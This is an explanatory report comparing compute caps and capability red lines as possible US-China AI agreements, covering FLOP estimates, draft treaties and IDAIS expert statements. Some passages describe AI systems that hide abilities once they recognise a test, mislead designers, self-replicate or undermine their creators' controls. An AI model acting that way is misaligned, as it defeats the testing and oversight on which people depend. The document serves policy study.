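# Compute Caps and Capability Red Lines: Which Could the United States and China Agree On?

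## Compute caps, capability red lines and what makes a limit negotiable

Researchers have proposed two kinds of international limit on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A compute cap sets a maximum amount of computing power that anyone may use to build an AI system. A capability red line bans AI systems that have a specific dangerous ability, such as making working copies of themselves without human approval, regardless of how much computing power was used to build them.

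Either limit would need both the United States and China, because most leading AI development happens there. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guessed that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, they thought another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

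### How to count compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, and also the chips and data centres that supply it. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training the strongest models takes thousands of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, not the number performed per second.

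For language models there is a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that the model reads. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4.

For example, Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has 235 billion parameters but activates only 22 billion of them for any one token. The rule uses only the active parameters. With 36 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (10²⁴ is a 1 with 24 zeros after it). Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on AI, lists the same figure. Using all 235 billion parameters would give an answer nearly eleven times too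 large.

The rule covers the main phase of training, and later phases add more compute. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to reason step by step, and Epoch AI lists the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1, at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An outsider who cannot see a model's parameters or data can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. That many H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. An H100 manages at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, so 16 of them running at half that rate would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

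### Four rules that people mix up

A compute cap forbids exceeding a set amount of computing power. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants a halt to work on superintelligence, have drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Other caps could apply to a data centre or to all the chips in a country.

A compute threshold triggers a duty, such as registration or testing, and forbids nothing by itself. The same draft has one at 10²² FLOP: between that level and the cap, a developer needs approval and has to accept monitoring. (The draft calls both numbers thresholds, which doesn't help. And an authority that can refuse approval can turn a threshold into something close to a cap.)

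A capability red line applies regardless of the FLOP count. The usual example comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing. It rules out any AI that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself without human approval, and unsanctioned self-improvement, in which it makes itself or a successor more capable without human approval. A red line can ban having such an ability, as this one does, or only using it.

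A rule on use limits what people may do with AI but not what they may build. One example is a promise that humans, never a machine, will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

These four rules would treat Alibaba's Qwen3 training run differently. The draft cap would have prohibited the run, which was almost five times the permitted size. A rule that only required registration above 10²² FLOP would have let Alibaba proceed once it had registered. Under a red line, the run's legality would depend on what the finished model could do, regardless of the run's size. The nuclear rule would let Alibaba train and sell the model freely, as long as no military gave it the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Actual proposals often combine several of these rules. The IDAIS statement, for example, also calls for registration of models and training runs above set levels of compute or capability.

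### Who is talking, and from what position

The IDAIS meetings are what diplomats call Track II talks, held between experts without official authority. The China-US AI Dialogue, which the two governments agreed to establish around President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, is Track I, meaning talks between governments. Experts can sign strongly worded statements because doing so commits no state to anything, while officials mostly move more slowly because they can commit a state. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that even a limited official dialogue matters because it shows a "green light from the top in China".

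The United States enters these talks with models roughly four to eight months ahead of China's on most measures. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about level overall with a model OpenAI had released the previous December.

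The size of the gap depends on how it is measured, though. China Daily reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models only about 3 percent behind on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI well below the newest leading systems in cyberattack skills. The gap may also be about to widen. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. A US rule in force since November 19 targets that access.

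The American lead in chips is far larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia. China has therefore stayed within months of the frontier with perhaps a seventh as much hardware as the United States. The effect of a limit would depend a good deal on how China did this.

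### Five questions to put to any limit

A limit is negotiable, in the sense that matters here, if two governments that distrust each other could each prefer it to having no deal, and could go on preferring it after signing. That comes down to five questions:

1. What does it cost each side?
2. Whom does it favour?
3. Do its terms mean the same thing to both?
4. Would a breach show?
5. Could each government carry it at home?

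A cap requires sacrifices from the day it takes effect. Scher and colleagues concede that theirs would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. Their limit is also far below the computing power used to train existing systems. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five hundred times the limit. A fixed cap would also rule out more each year, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A red line requires no sacrifices until a system comes near it. How much it requires after that depends on whether the companies' current work leads toward the forbidden ability.

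Governments also care about relative gains, meaning what one side gains or loses compared with its rival, and the same compute cap can affect two countries very unequally. Qwen3-Max, one of the largest Chinese training runs of 2025, used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to another rough estimate by Epoch AI. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP that year would have blocked Grok 4 but not Qwen3-Max. If a cap instead applied to each country's total chips, freezing current shares would prevent China from catching up, while giving both countries the same allowance would eliminate most of the United States' advantage.

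*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) examines what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down without a deal with China. Some of China's capability is homegrown, and some derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the derived part is large, Chinese progress would slow when American progress slowed, and Washington would lose less of its lead under a limit than the count in months suggests. If it is small, the gap would close quickly.

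A capability red line will first constrain whichever developer gets near it first, and judging by current progress, that is probably an American company. It still looks more even-handed than a compute cap because it has no number to negotiate.

Compute caps are easier to define than capability red lines because a FLOP means the same thing in both countries. Negotiators would still have to agree on what to count, since a distilled model benefits from someone else's much larger training run while its own total stays small, but they could write a counting rule for that. A red line against a model improving itself without human approval is harder to define. Suppose an engineer tells a model to write the training code for its successor overnight and approves the result in the morning. Washington and Beijing could sign the same text and still disagree about whether a human had approved the improvement.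 China Daily reported that James Andrew Lewis, a policy expert who has taken part in negotiations with China, told a Brookings audience in October 2026 that arms control is not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said the two sides perceive the risks differently and the data such negotiations need does not exist.

Inspectors can check compliance with a compute cap by looking for hardware, because a big training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised AI chips. Chips can still be moved undetected in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and the middle of that range would be about a third of all the compute China has. To check compliance with a red line, inspectors have to find out what a piece of software can do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, listed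 several topics for US-Chinese technical exchange, including how to test systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. If a system hides an ability during testing, its owner could be violating the agreement without knowing it.

Each government would also need domestic support for the deal. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. An American president would have to contend with the AI companies and their investors, and a formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Beijing could see a compute cap as agreeing to a permanent version of US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. A red line, by contrast, would not require either government to shut down any data centres.

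### The common view, and the doubt about it

Most of these considerations favor red lines, which explains the common view that red lines are easy to agree on and compute caps are hard. Neither government wants software that copies itself out of human control, and banning it would take no chips from either country or change which one is ahead. A compute cap would set both countries back immediately, one more than the other.

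The main doubt about red lines is that they may be easy to sign because they ban what no system can do yet, so nobody has to stop doing anything. Keeping the promise becomes hard later, when one country's developers approach the line, believe they are ahead, and have to give something up every month they hold back. A government that accepts a compute cap confronts that difficulty before it signs. If this is right, the two limits differ mainly in when they become hard to accept, and a quick signature on a red line is weak evidence that either country would keep to it.

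Defenders of red lines can answer that the two countries should sign early, while neither knows for certain which will reach the line first. IDAIS likewise asked for methods of testing the lines before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing them. Whether this argument holds depends on how close systems already are to the lines, and on whether a government that gave up nothing by signing would keep its promise once it had a reason to regret it.

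## What draft compute caps would cost each country

Several draft treaties are detailed enough to indicate what the United States and China would each have to give up under a compute cap. They are weak evidence of what either government wants, because outsiders wrote them.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed of these drafts in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers can do it safely. They think the halt might have to last decades.

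The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would apply to new runs. Developers could keep using the models they already have, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train any of them further. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to an international technical body and get written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. Either could refuse, so a Chinese official could block a company in California from training a model with even a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's compute.

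Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, and move it into declared and monitored buildings. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, because developers could otherwise get the same abilities from fewer operations, which would gradually weaken the cap.

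The United States and China would be the only initial members of the executive council, and every decision would need both countries' agreement. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same FLOP limits but a council of fifteen countries that made most decisions by majority vote, so the other members could have outvoted either power. Washington and Beijing seem more likely to accept the two-member council. But because a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's consensus, either country could veto an inspection of itself.

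Leaving the agreement would be very expensive, because a government would first have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It would also have to give twelve months' notice. An American president who inherited the agreement and disliked it would face the same conditions. If a country left and then worked toward superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or military force.

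### What Washington and Beijing would each hand over

Some of these articles would hurt one country more than the other. The agreement would presume approval for sales of AI chips between members, which would reverse much of the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, so Washington could go on blocking them. The agreement would also restrict research into making AI chips and designing better ones, so China would have to give up much of its effort to stop depending on foreign suppliers.

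Each country would have to let the other interview its AI researchers, and would have to offer asylum to people who report violations. Beijing would probably find the asylum clause harder to accept. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors without formally joining, as it already does for nuclear safeguards.

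Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up the American lead, but its articles suggest that the loss would be slower and less complete. American companies would keep their best existing models, and no Chinese developer could lawfully start a training run large enough to match them in the usual way. The United States would also keep most of the world's AI chips for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training and running models for users, so about half of its chips could have kept running models for users as before. The agreement would keep the United States from extending its lead, and China could no longer close the gap by training larger models.

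### Why the limit is so low

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the numbers behind the strictest compute cap. MIRI would prefer something like a capability red line, which would limit what AI systems can do, but it saw no way to enforce one in time. Developers only learn what a model can do after they have trained it, and by then it might be too late to contain. They can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, so MIRI settled for a compute cap.

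Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous system. AI companies use scaling laws, which predict how a model's errors on text it wasn't trained on shrink as training compute grows. Using these laws to set a safe limit would require translating those errors into abilities such as doing AI research, which nobody can do reliably. The laws also apply only if algorithms and data stay the same, and both have been improving quickly. MIRI therefore calls its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble that this is too little compute to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts.

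Given that uncertainty, and signs that the best models were already getting close to dangerous abilities in biology and AI research, MIRI chose a limit well below the frontier. It compared the risk to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. It also expected the agreement to take a year or two to come into force. The compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, so by then a training run at the cap could produce a model that would have needed 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI wrote its proposal.

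A higher cap would be easier to police, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI knew this but gave it little weight. The lower limit of 10²² FLOP is meant to keep hobbyists from breaking the rules by accident.

The political will for a cap is missing now, but Scher and colleagues expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the risk. They sketch a path that starts with much less demanding promises. The two presidents would first issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. Advance notice of large training runs, which is something like a compute threshold, would follow. Negotiations on the cap would come only after that.

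### How much computing 10²⁴ FLOP is

Developers rarely get an H100's full 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones, a run at the cap looks like this:

1,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 2.5 million seconds ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

A thousand H100s would take 29 days to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate 11.7 days because they assume a less precise number format, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast, and slightly better use of the hardware. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

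The cap is tiny by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If each ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would reach the cap in 24 minutes.

Outsiders can only estimate the size of the largest American training runs. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 as probably one of them. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the same forum, gets about the same number by assuming roughly 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their top speed in the less precise number format. Both estimates could be substantially wrong, but they would have to be more than a thousand times too high for such a run to fall under the cap.

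For China, DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek V4*, gives enough detail to calculate training compute directly. V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, so the main training phase took at least 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Training run or limit | FLOP | Multiple of the MIRI cap | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
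| MIRI cap | 10²⁴ | 1 | 29 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (China, 2026) | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 9 | 9 months |
| Qwen3-Max (China, 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 15 | 14 months |
| Grok 4 (US, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 40 years |
| Largest US runs of 2026 (rough estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 | 103 years |

Both countries would have to shrink their largest runs, the United States by a factor of about 1,300 and China by a factor of perhaps 15. The sacrifice is less unequal than those factors suggest, because the extra American compute has produced a lead of only months. CAISI estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months, but says it felt wider. DeepSeek got that close with less than a hundredth of the compute in the largest American runs.

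### Three other ways to set a cap

An earlier treaty draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil sets the same cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and requires safeguards from 10²¹ FLOP upward. Countries would give up more under it than under MIRI's version because it would ban possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. Read literally, it would oblige China to switch off Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, and the United States to switch off nearly every leading chatbot. Scher and colleagues gave up on such a ban for older models because companies have already released many of them for anyone to download. But Miotti and Wasil's draft would let a country leave on six months' notice without surrendering its chips.

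Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a much higher cap. Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He would prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP, require developers to report runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and limit how fast a system may run to 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. No system had used 10²⁷ FLOP when Aguirre wrote, so the cap would not have stopped any earlier training run.

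The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If the forum estimates are right, the largest American runs have now reached Aguirre's cap. Qwen3-Max used about 1/67 of the compute the cap would allow. At fivefold growth a year, a Chinese developer starting from that level would need more than two and a half years to reach the cap, and until then it would restrict only American companies.

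Some of Aguirre's other rules would burden China more. He counts a larger model's compute toward the total of any model trained on its answers, so a small Chinese model distilled from a huge American one could exceed the cap because of the American model's compute alone. The MIRI draft counts only the operations that adjust the new model's own parameters. Aguirre would also require large clusters to ask a remote "governor" for regular permission to keep computing. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips, which for many Chinese data centres would be Nvidia. He allows other arrangements, including permission from several governors at once, and Beijing would surely insist on one of those.

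He would have the United States move first. Its government would ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap, and would warn other countries that it could lift the pause if they didn't follow. A treaty with China would come later. This order makes the first step easier to take, but the United States would give up training runs before it knows whether China will do the same.

Before Xi's September visit to the United States, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger (2026) proposed in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* that the two countries limit the electrical capacity, in gigawatts, of the new data centres they build. He gave no number. He argues that AI systems that improve themselves will need enormous new capacity, so even a crude limit would delay them, and that very large data centres are visible from space.

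Wenger thinks both countries would gain from a slowdown. Businesses are years away from making full use of existing models, so AI companies could let their revenue catch up with their spending if they all slowed down together. China would have time to build up demand at home and rely less on exports, and the United States could fix its energy supply. He admits a slowdown would probably cause a stock market correction, but he prefers that to a larger one later. An American president might not, since the correction would come during his term and he would get little credit for avoiding the larger one.

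A gigawatt also powers more compute as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and about 900,000 two years later. Under a cap on power, each country could keep adding compute by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, and the country with better chips would gain more.

### Dividing up 10 units and 2

To illustrate why the two countries would disagree about a compute cap, suppose the leading country has 10 units of compute and the follower has 2.

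| Outcome | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap at 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Freeze at present stocks | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 | 8 |
| Agreed 3 to 1, leader scraps 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 to 1 | 4 |
| Agreed 3 to 1, follower builds 1.3 | 10 | 3.3 | 3 to 1 | 6.7 |
| No deal, both double | 20 | 4 | 5 to 1 | 16 |

Under the equal cap, the leader gives up 8 units and the follower gives up nothing, so the follower would like it and the leader would reject it. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. They mention the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each phased out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. But those two countries made cuts of broadly similar size, while an equal compute cap would require cuts only from the leader.

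The leader would prefer a freeze, since it would keep all its compute and its 5 to 1 lead. The follower would give up its chance to catch up under one. Wenger's limit on new data centres would be close to a freeze if both countries got small allowances, because it doesn't restrict existing ones.

An equal cap set above both countries' stocks, at 12 for example, would not require either to scrap anything. The leader could grow by a fifth and the follower sixfold, so the leader would still lose its advantage, but later. Aguirre's cap on training runs also started above existing levels.

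An agreed ratio between 1 to 1 and 5 to 1 looks like the natural compromise. The two sides would then have to agree on the number, and after that on whether the leader scraps compute or the follower builds more. They would also have to choose what to measure, and each government could defend the measure that suited it. By the share of AI compute supplied since 2022, the American advantage is about 7 to 1. A comparison of large data centres might start from Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), which puts the Horinger site at 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The estimates of the largest training runs give something like 90 to 1.

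The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, another of Scher and colleagues' precedents, shows that rivals can agree on a ratio, but that a country with a smaller share may later withdraw. It set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Japanese naval leaders had wanted 70 percent of the American figure and resented getting 60. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

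A cap could still suit the country with less compute, even one that leaves it behind. Suppose each government scores an outcome like this:

score = own compute + w × (own compute − rival's compute)

Here w is the weight it puts on the gap. If there is no deal and both countries double their stocks, the follower scores 4 − 16w. Under a freeze it scores 2 − 8w, which is better whenever w is more than 1/4. The follower gives up 2 units of growth, but it stops the gap from widening from 8 to 16. An equal cap at 2 is better still, and beats having no deal whenever w is more than 1/8. (A government that cares only about the ratio would see no benefit in the freeze, since it is 5 to 1 either way.)

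The result depends on what the follower expects to happen without a deal. If it expects its own chip industry to take it to 10 units while the leader reaches only 12, it would reject a freeze. But a leader with the same forecast might want one, because a freeze would give it 10 + 8w instead of 12 + 2w, which is better when w is more than 1/3. So a freeze appeals mostly to whichever country expects to lose ground, and the two will rarely both expect that at once.

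Both countries would usually accept a cap only if at least one of them cared about something other than compute. Scher and colleagues think that fear of superintelligence could be enough, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should persuade governments to act. The leading country might give up 8 units if it believed in this danger, but otherwise it would see the cap only as a loss that helps its rival catch up.

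## What Chinese and Western experts have signed together

Since 2023, some of the best-known AI scientists in China and the West have signed several joint statements on how to prevent humans from losing control of advanced AI. They have asked for red lines and the registration of powerful systems, but not for a cap on compute.

Most of the statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have met five times. The founders are Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

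### From Oxford to Beijing

The first group met near Oxford in October 2023. Tsinghua AIR, the research institute that Zhang founded, reported that more than 20 scientists and policy experts attended and that some signed the statement. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions.

The signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above some level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted red lines, though they did not say where these should be. If a system crossed one, its developer would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy.

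The second group, which met in Beijing in March 2024, did. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, 13 of them from Chinese institutions. They included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Nobody from a leading American AI company signed. The group agreed on five red lines:

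| Red line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do | What negotiators would have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create systems at least as able, without human approval and assistance | "explicit" approval |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence unduly | "unduly" |
| Weapons | Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or break the chemical or biological weapons conventions | "substantially" |
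| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | "serious" |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other lines | "consistently" |

The red line on power seeking is the vaguest. A trading program that makes its owner rich arguably gains influence, and the signatories did not say how much is too much. That line also covers only what a system does, which its owner could record. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system is able to do, which someone has to test. The deception line protects those tests, which are unreliable if the system can mislead the tester.

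The statement's call for registration shows that the same scientists did not object to using compute as a measure, though they named no figure. Under IDAIS's plan, a developer would have to register any system above the threshold with the government, then show that it would not cross a red line. The scientists also proposed that countries whose regulations failed an international audit should lose access to global markets.

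### What counts as human approval

The first red line lets an AI system improve itself if people approve and assist. AI companies already use models to help build new ones, so this exception largely determines whether the red line would stop any of their current work.

The exception requires both approval and assistance. If AI agents design, program and run the training of the next model, and a manager only signs a form, somebody has approved the work but nobody has helped with it. A strict reader would call this a breach, while a lenient reader would say the ban only covers systems that can do all this with neither approval nor help. The signatories also left open whether the manager has to approve each change, each training run or a whole year's work.

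A later version leaves out assistance. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 petition, give as one example a ban on systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. They describe this as a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but under their wording the manager's signature would be enough, and minor improvements would not need one.

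Banning an ability is also difficult because a model that can improve itself with permission usually has the skill to do so without it. Security measures, such as limits on which computers the model can reach, prevent this. A developer could therefore comply by keeping its model weak or by securing a strong one, and inspectors would have to test the security as well as the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the parameters it learned in training), anyone can run it without those security measures, so only a weak model would comply. Open models dominate Chinese AI, while the leading American companies mostly keep their best models private, so this red line could restrict China more than it first appears.

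In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines at a closed session in London. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants pointed out that AI systems were already helping to improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. They expected governments and companies to invoke national security and to claim that superficial human oversight satisfied the rule. They thought no universal red line on self-improvement was possible without coordination between the United States and China.

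One idea they discussed was an outright ban on systems that update their own weights in real time. This would be much clearer than the Beijing red line because it would make no exception for approved updates. But a company could obey the ban and still have AI agents do all the work of training a separate successor system.

### How the requests changed after Beijing

At their third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to how a government could enforce the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above them would need a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is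 safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. The signatories this time included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, an American AI company, and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie.

The Venice group also asked for research into how one country could check another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. They suggested audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. This would be a ban, but they did not propose defining the banned models by compute.

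The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about deception. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reports in its *Special Edition* (2025) that the signatories called for "global verifiable behavioral red lines". A ban on behaviour restricts a company less than a ban on an ability, since the company can keep a system with a dangerous skill as long as the system never uses it. But a breach may show only after the system has misbehaved. Concordia AI also noted that earlier statements had put most of the danger in the future, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' controls and had shown a tendency to do so.

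The fifth group met in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell among the signatories. The declaration focuses on attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. The signatories predict that such people will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and say that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate a response (Tsinghua AIR, 2026). They do not mention the Beijing red lines, and they discuss loss of control over AI only as a later danger for which the world should prepare.

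Going by the London group's description, AI systems had at least come close to crossing the Beijing line on cyberattacks, and may already have crossed it. The group wrote that some systems could carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. It also wrote that leading systems outperformed experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

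In Beijing the scientists said that no system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. In London they asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put these in a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. For biology, they asked developers to filter training data and restrict the most dangerous abilities to vetted users. A company could still build such a system under either of the London proposals.

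The change of subject partly explains this. Defenders need AI with the same skills as attackers to find and repair flaws, so controlling access makes more sense than banning the skill. But a ban on an ability may also become harder to insist on once companies have it. Several people who signed the red lines in Beijing were asking for a threshold two years later, even though none of them had a national lead to protect. A government with such a lead would be under much more pressure to settle for a threshold.

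The London proposals would also affect the two countries unequally. The signatories thought delaying a release was especially important when the model's weights would be published, because a developer cannot recall published weights. Such delays would probably hold up more Chinese releases than American ones.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, reached a much wider group than IDAIS. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have since signed it. It asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December.

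Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, all regular IDAIS signatories, signed as individuals. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Research Institute, Z.ai and Zeng's institute signed as organisations. No leading American AI company did, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as an individual.

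The signatories committed to very little, because the campaign endorses no specific red line. Its organisers offer examples but leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They also left out the word "extinction", which would have kept most of the organisations and former heads of state from signing. Z.ai therefore promised less by joining the Global Call than its chief executive had by signing in Beijing.

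The organisers argue that red lines are the minimum that rival states can agree on. They have had some success at the United Nations, where Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities at a meeting on AI governance in July 2026, according to IISD (2026). But their list of governments that took part in their first six workshops includes neither the United States nor China.

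### Nuclear systems, cyberattacks and a hotline

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy run a separate dialogue on AI and national security. It began in October 2019, according to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and several of its members have worked in government. Sisson and another participant, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals in September 2026, about two weeks before President Xi was due in Washington. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the proposals.

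Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, which builds on an understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in 2024. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. These rules all govern how AI is used, so none would restrict self-improvement.

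Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different amount of machine autonomy. The Beijing signatories left the same problem unsolved by not defining "approval".

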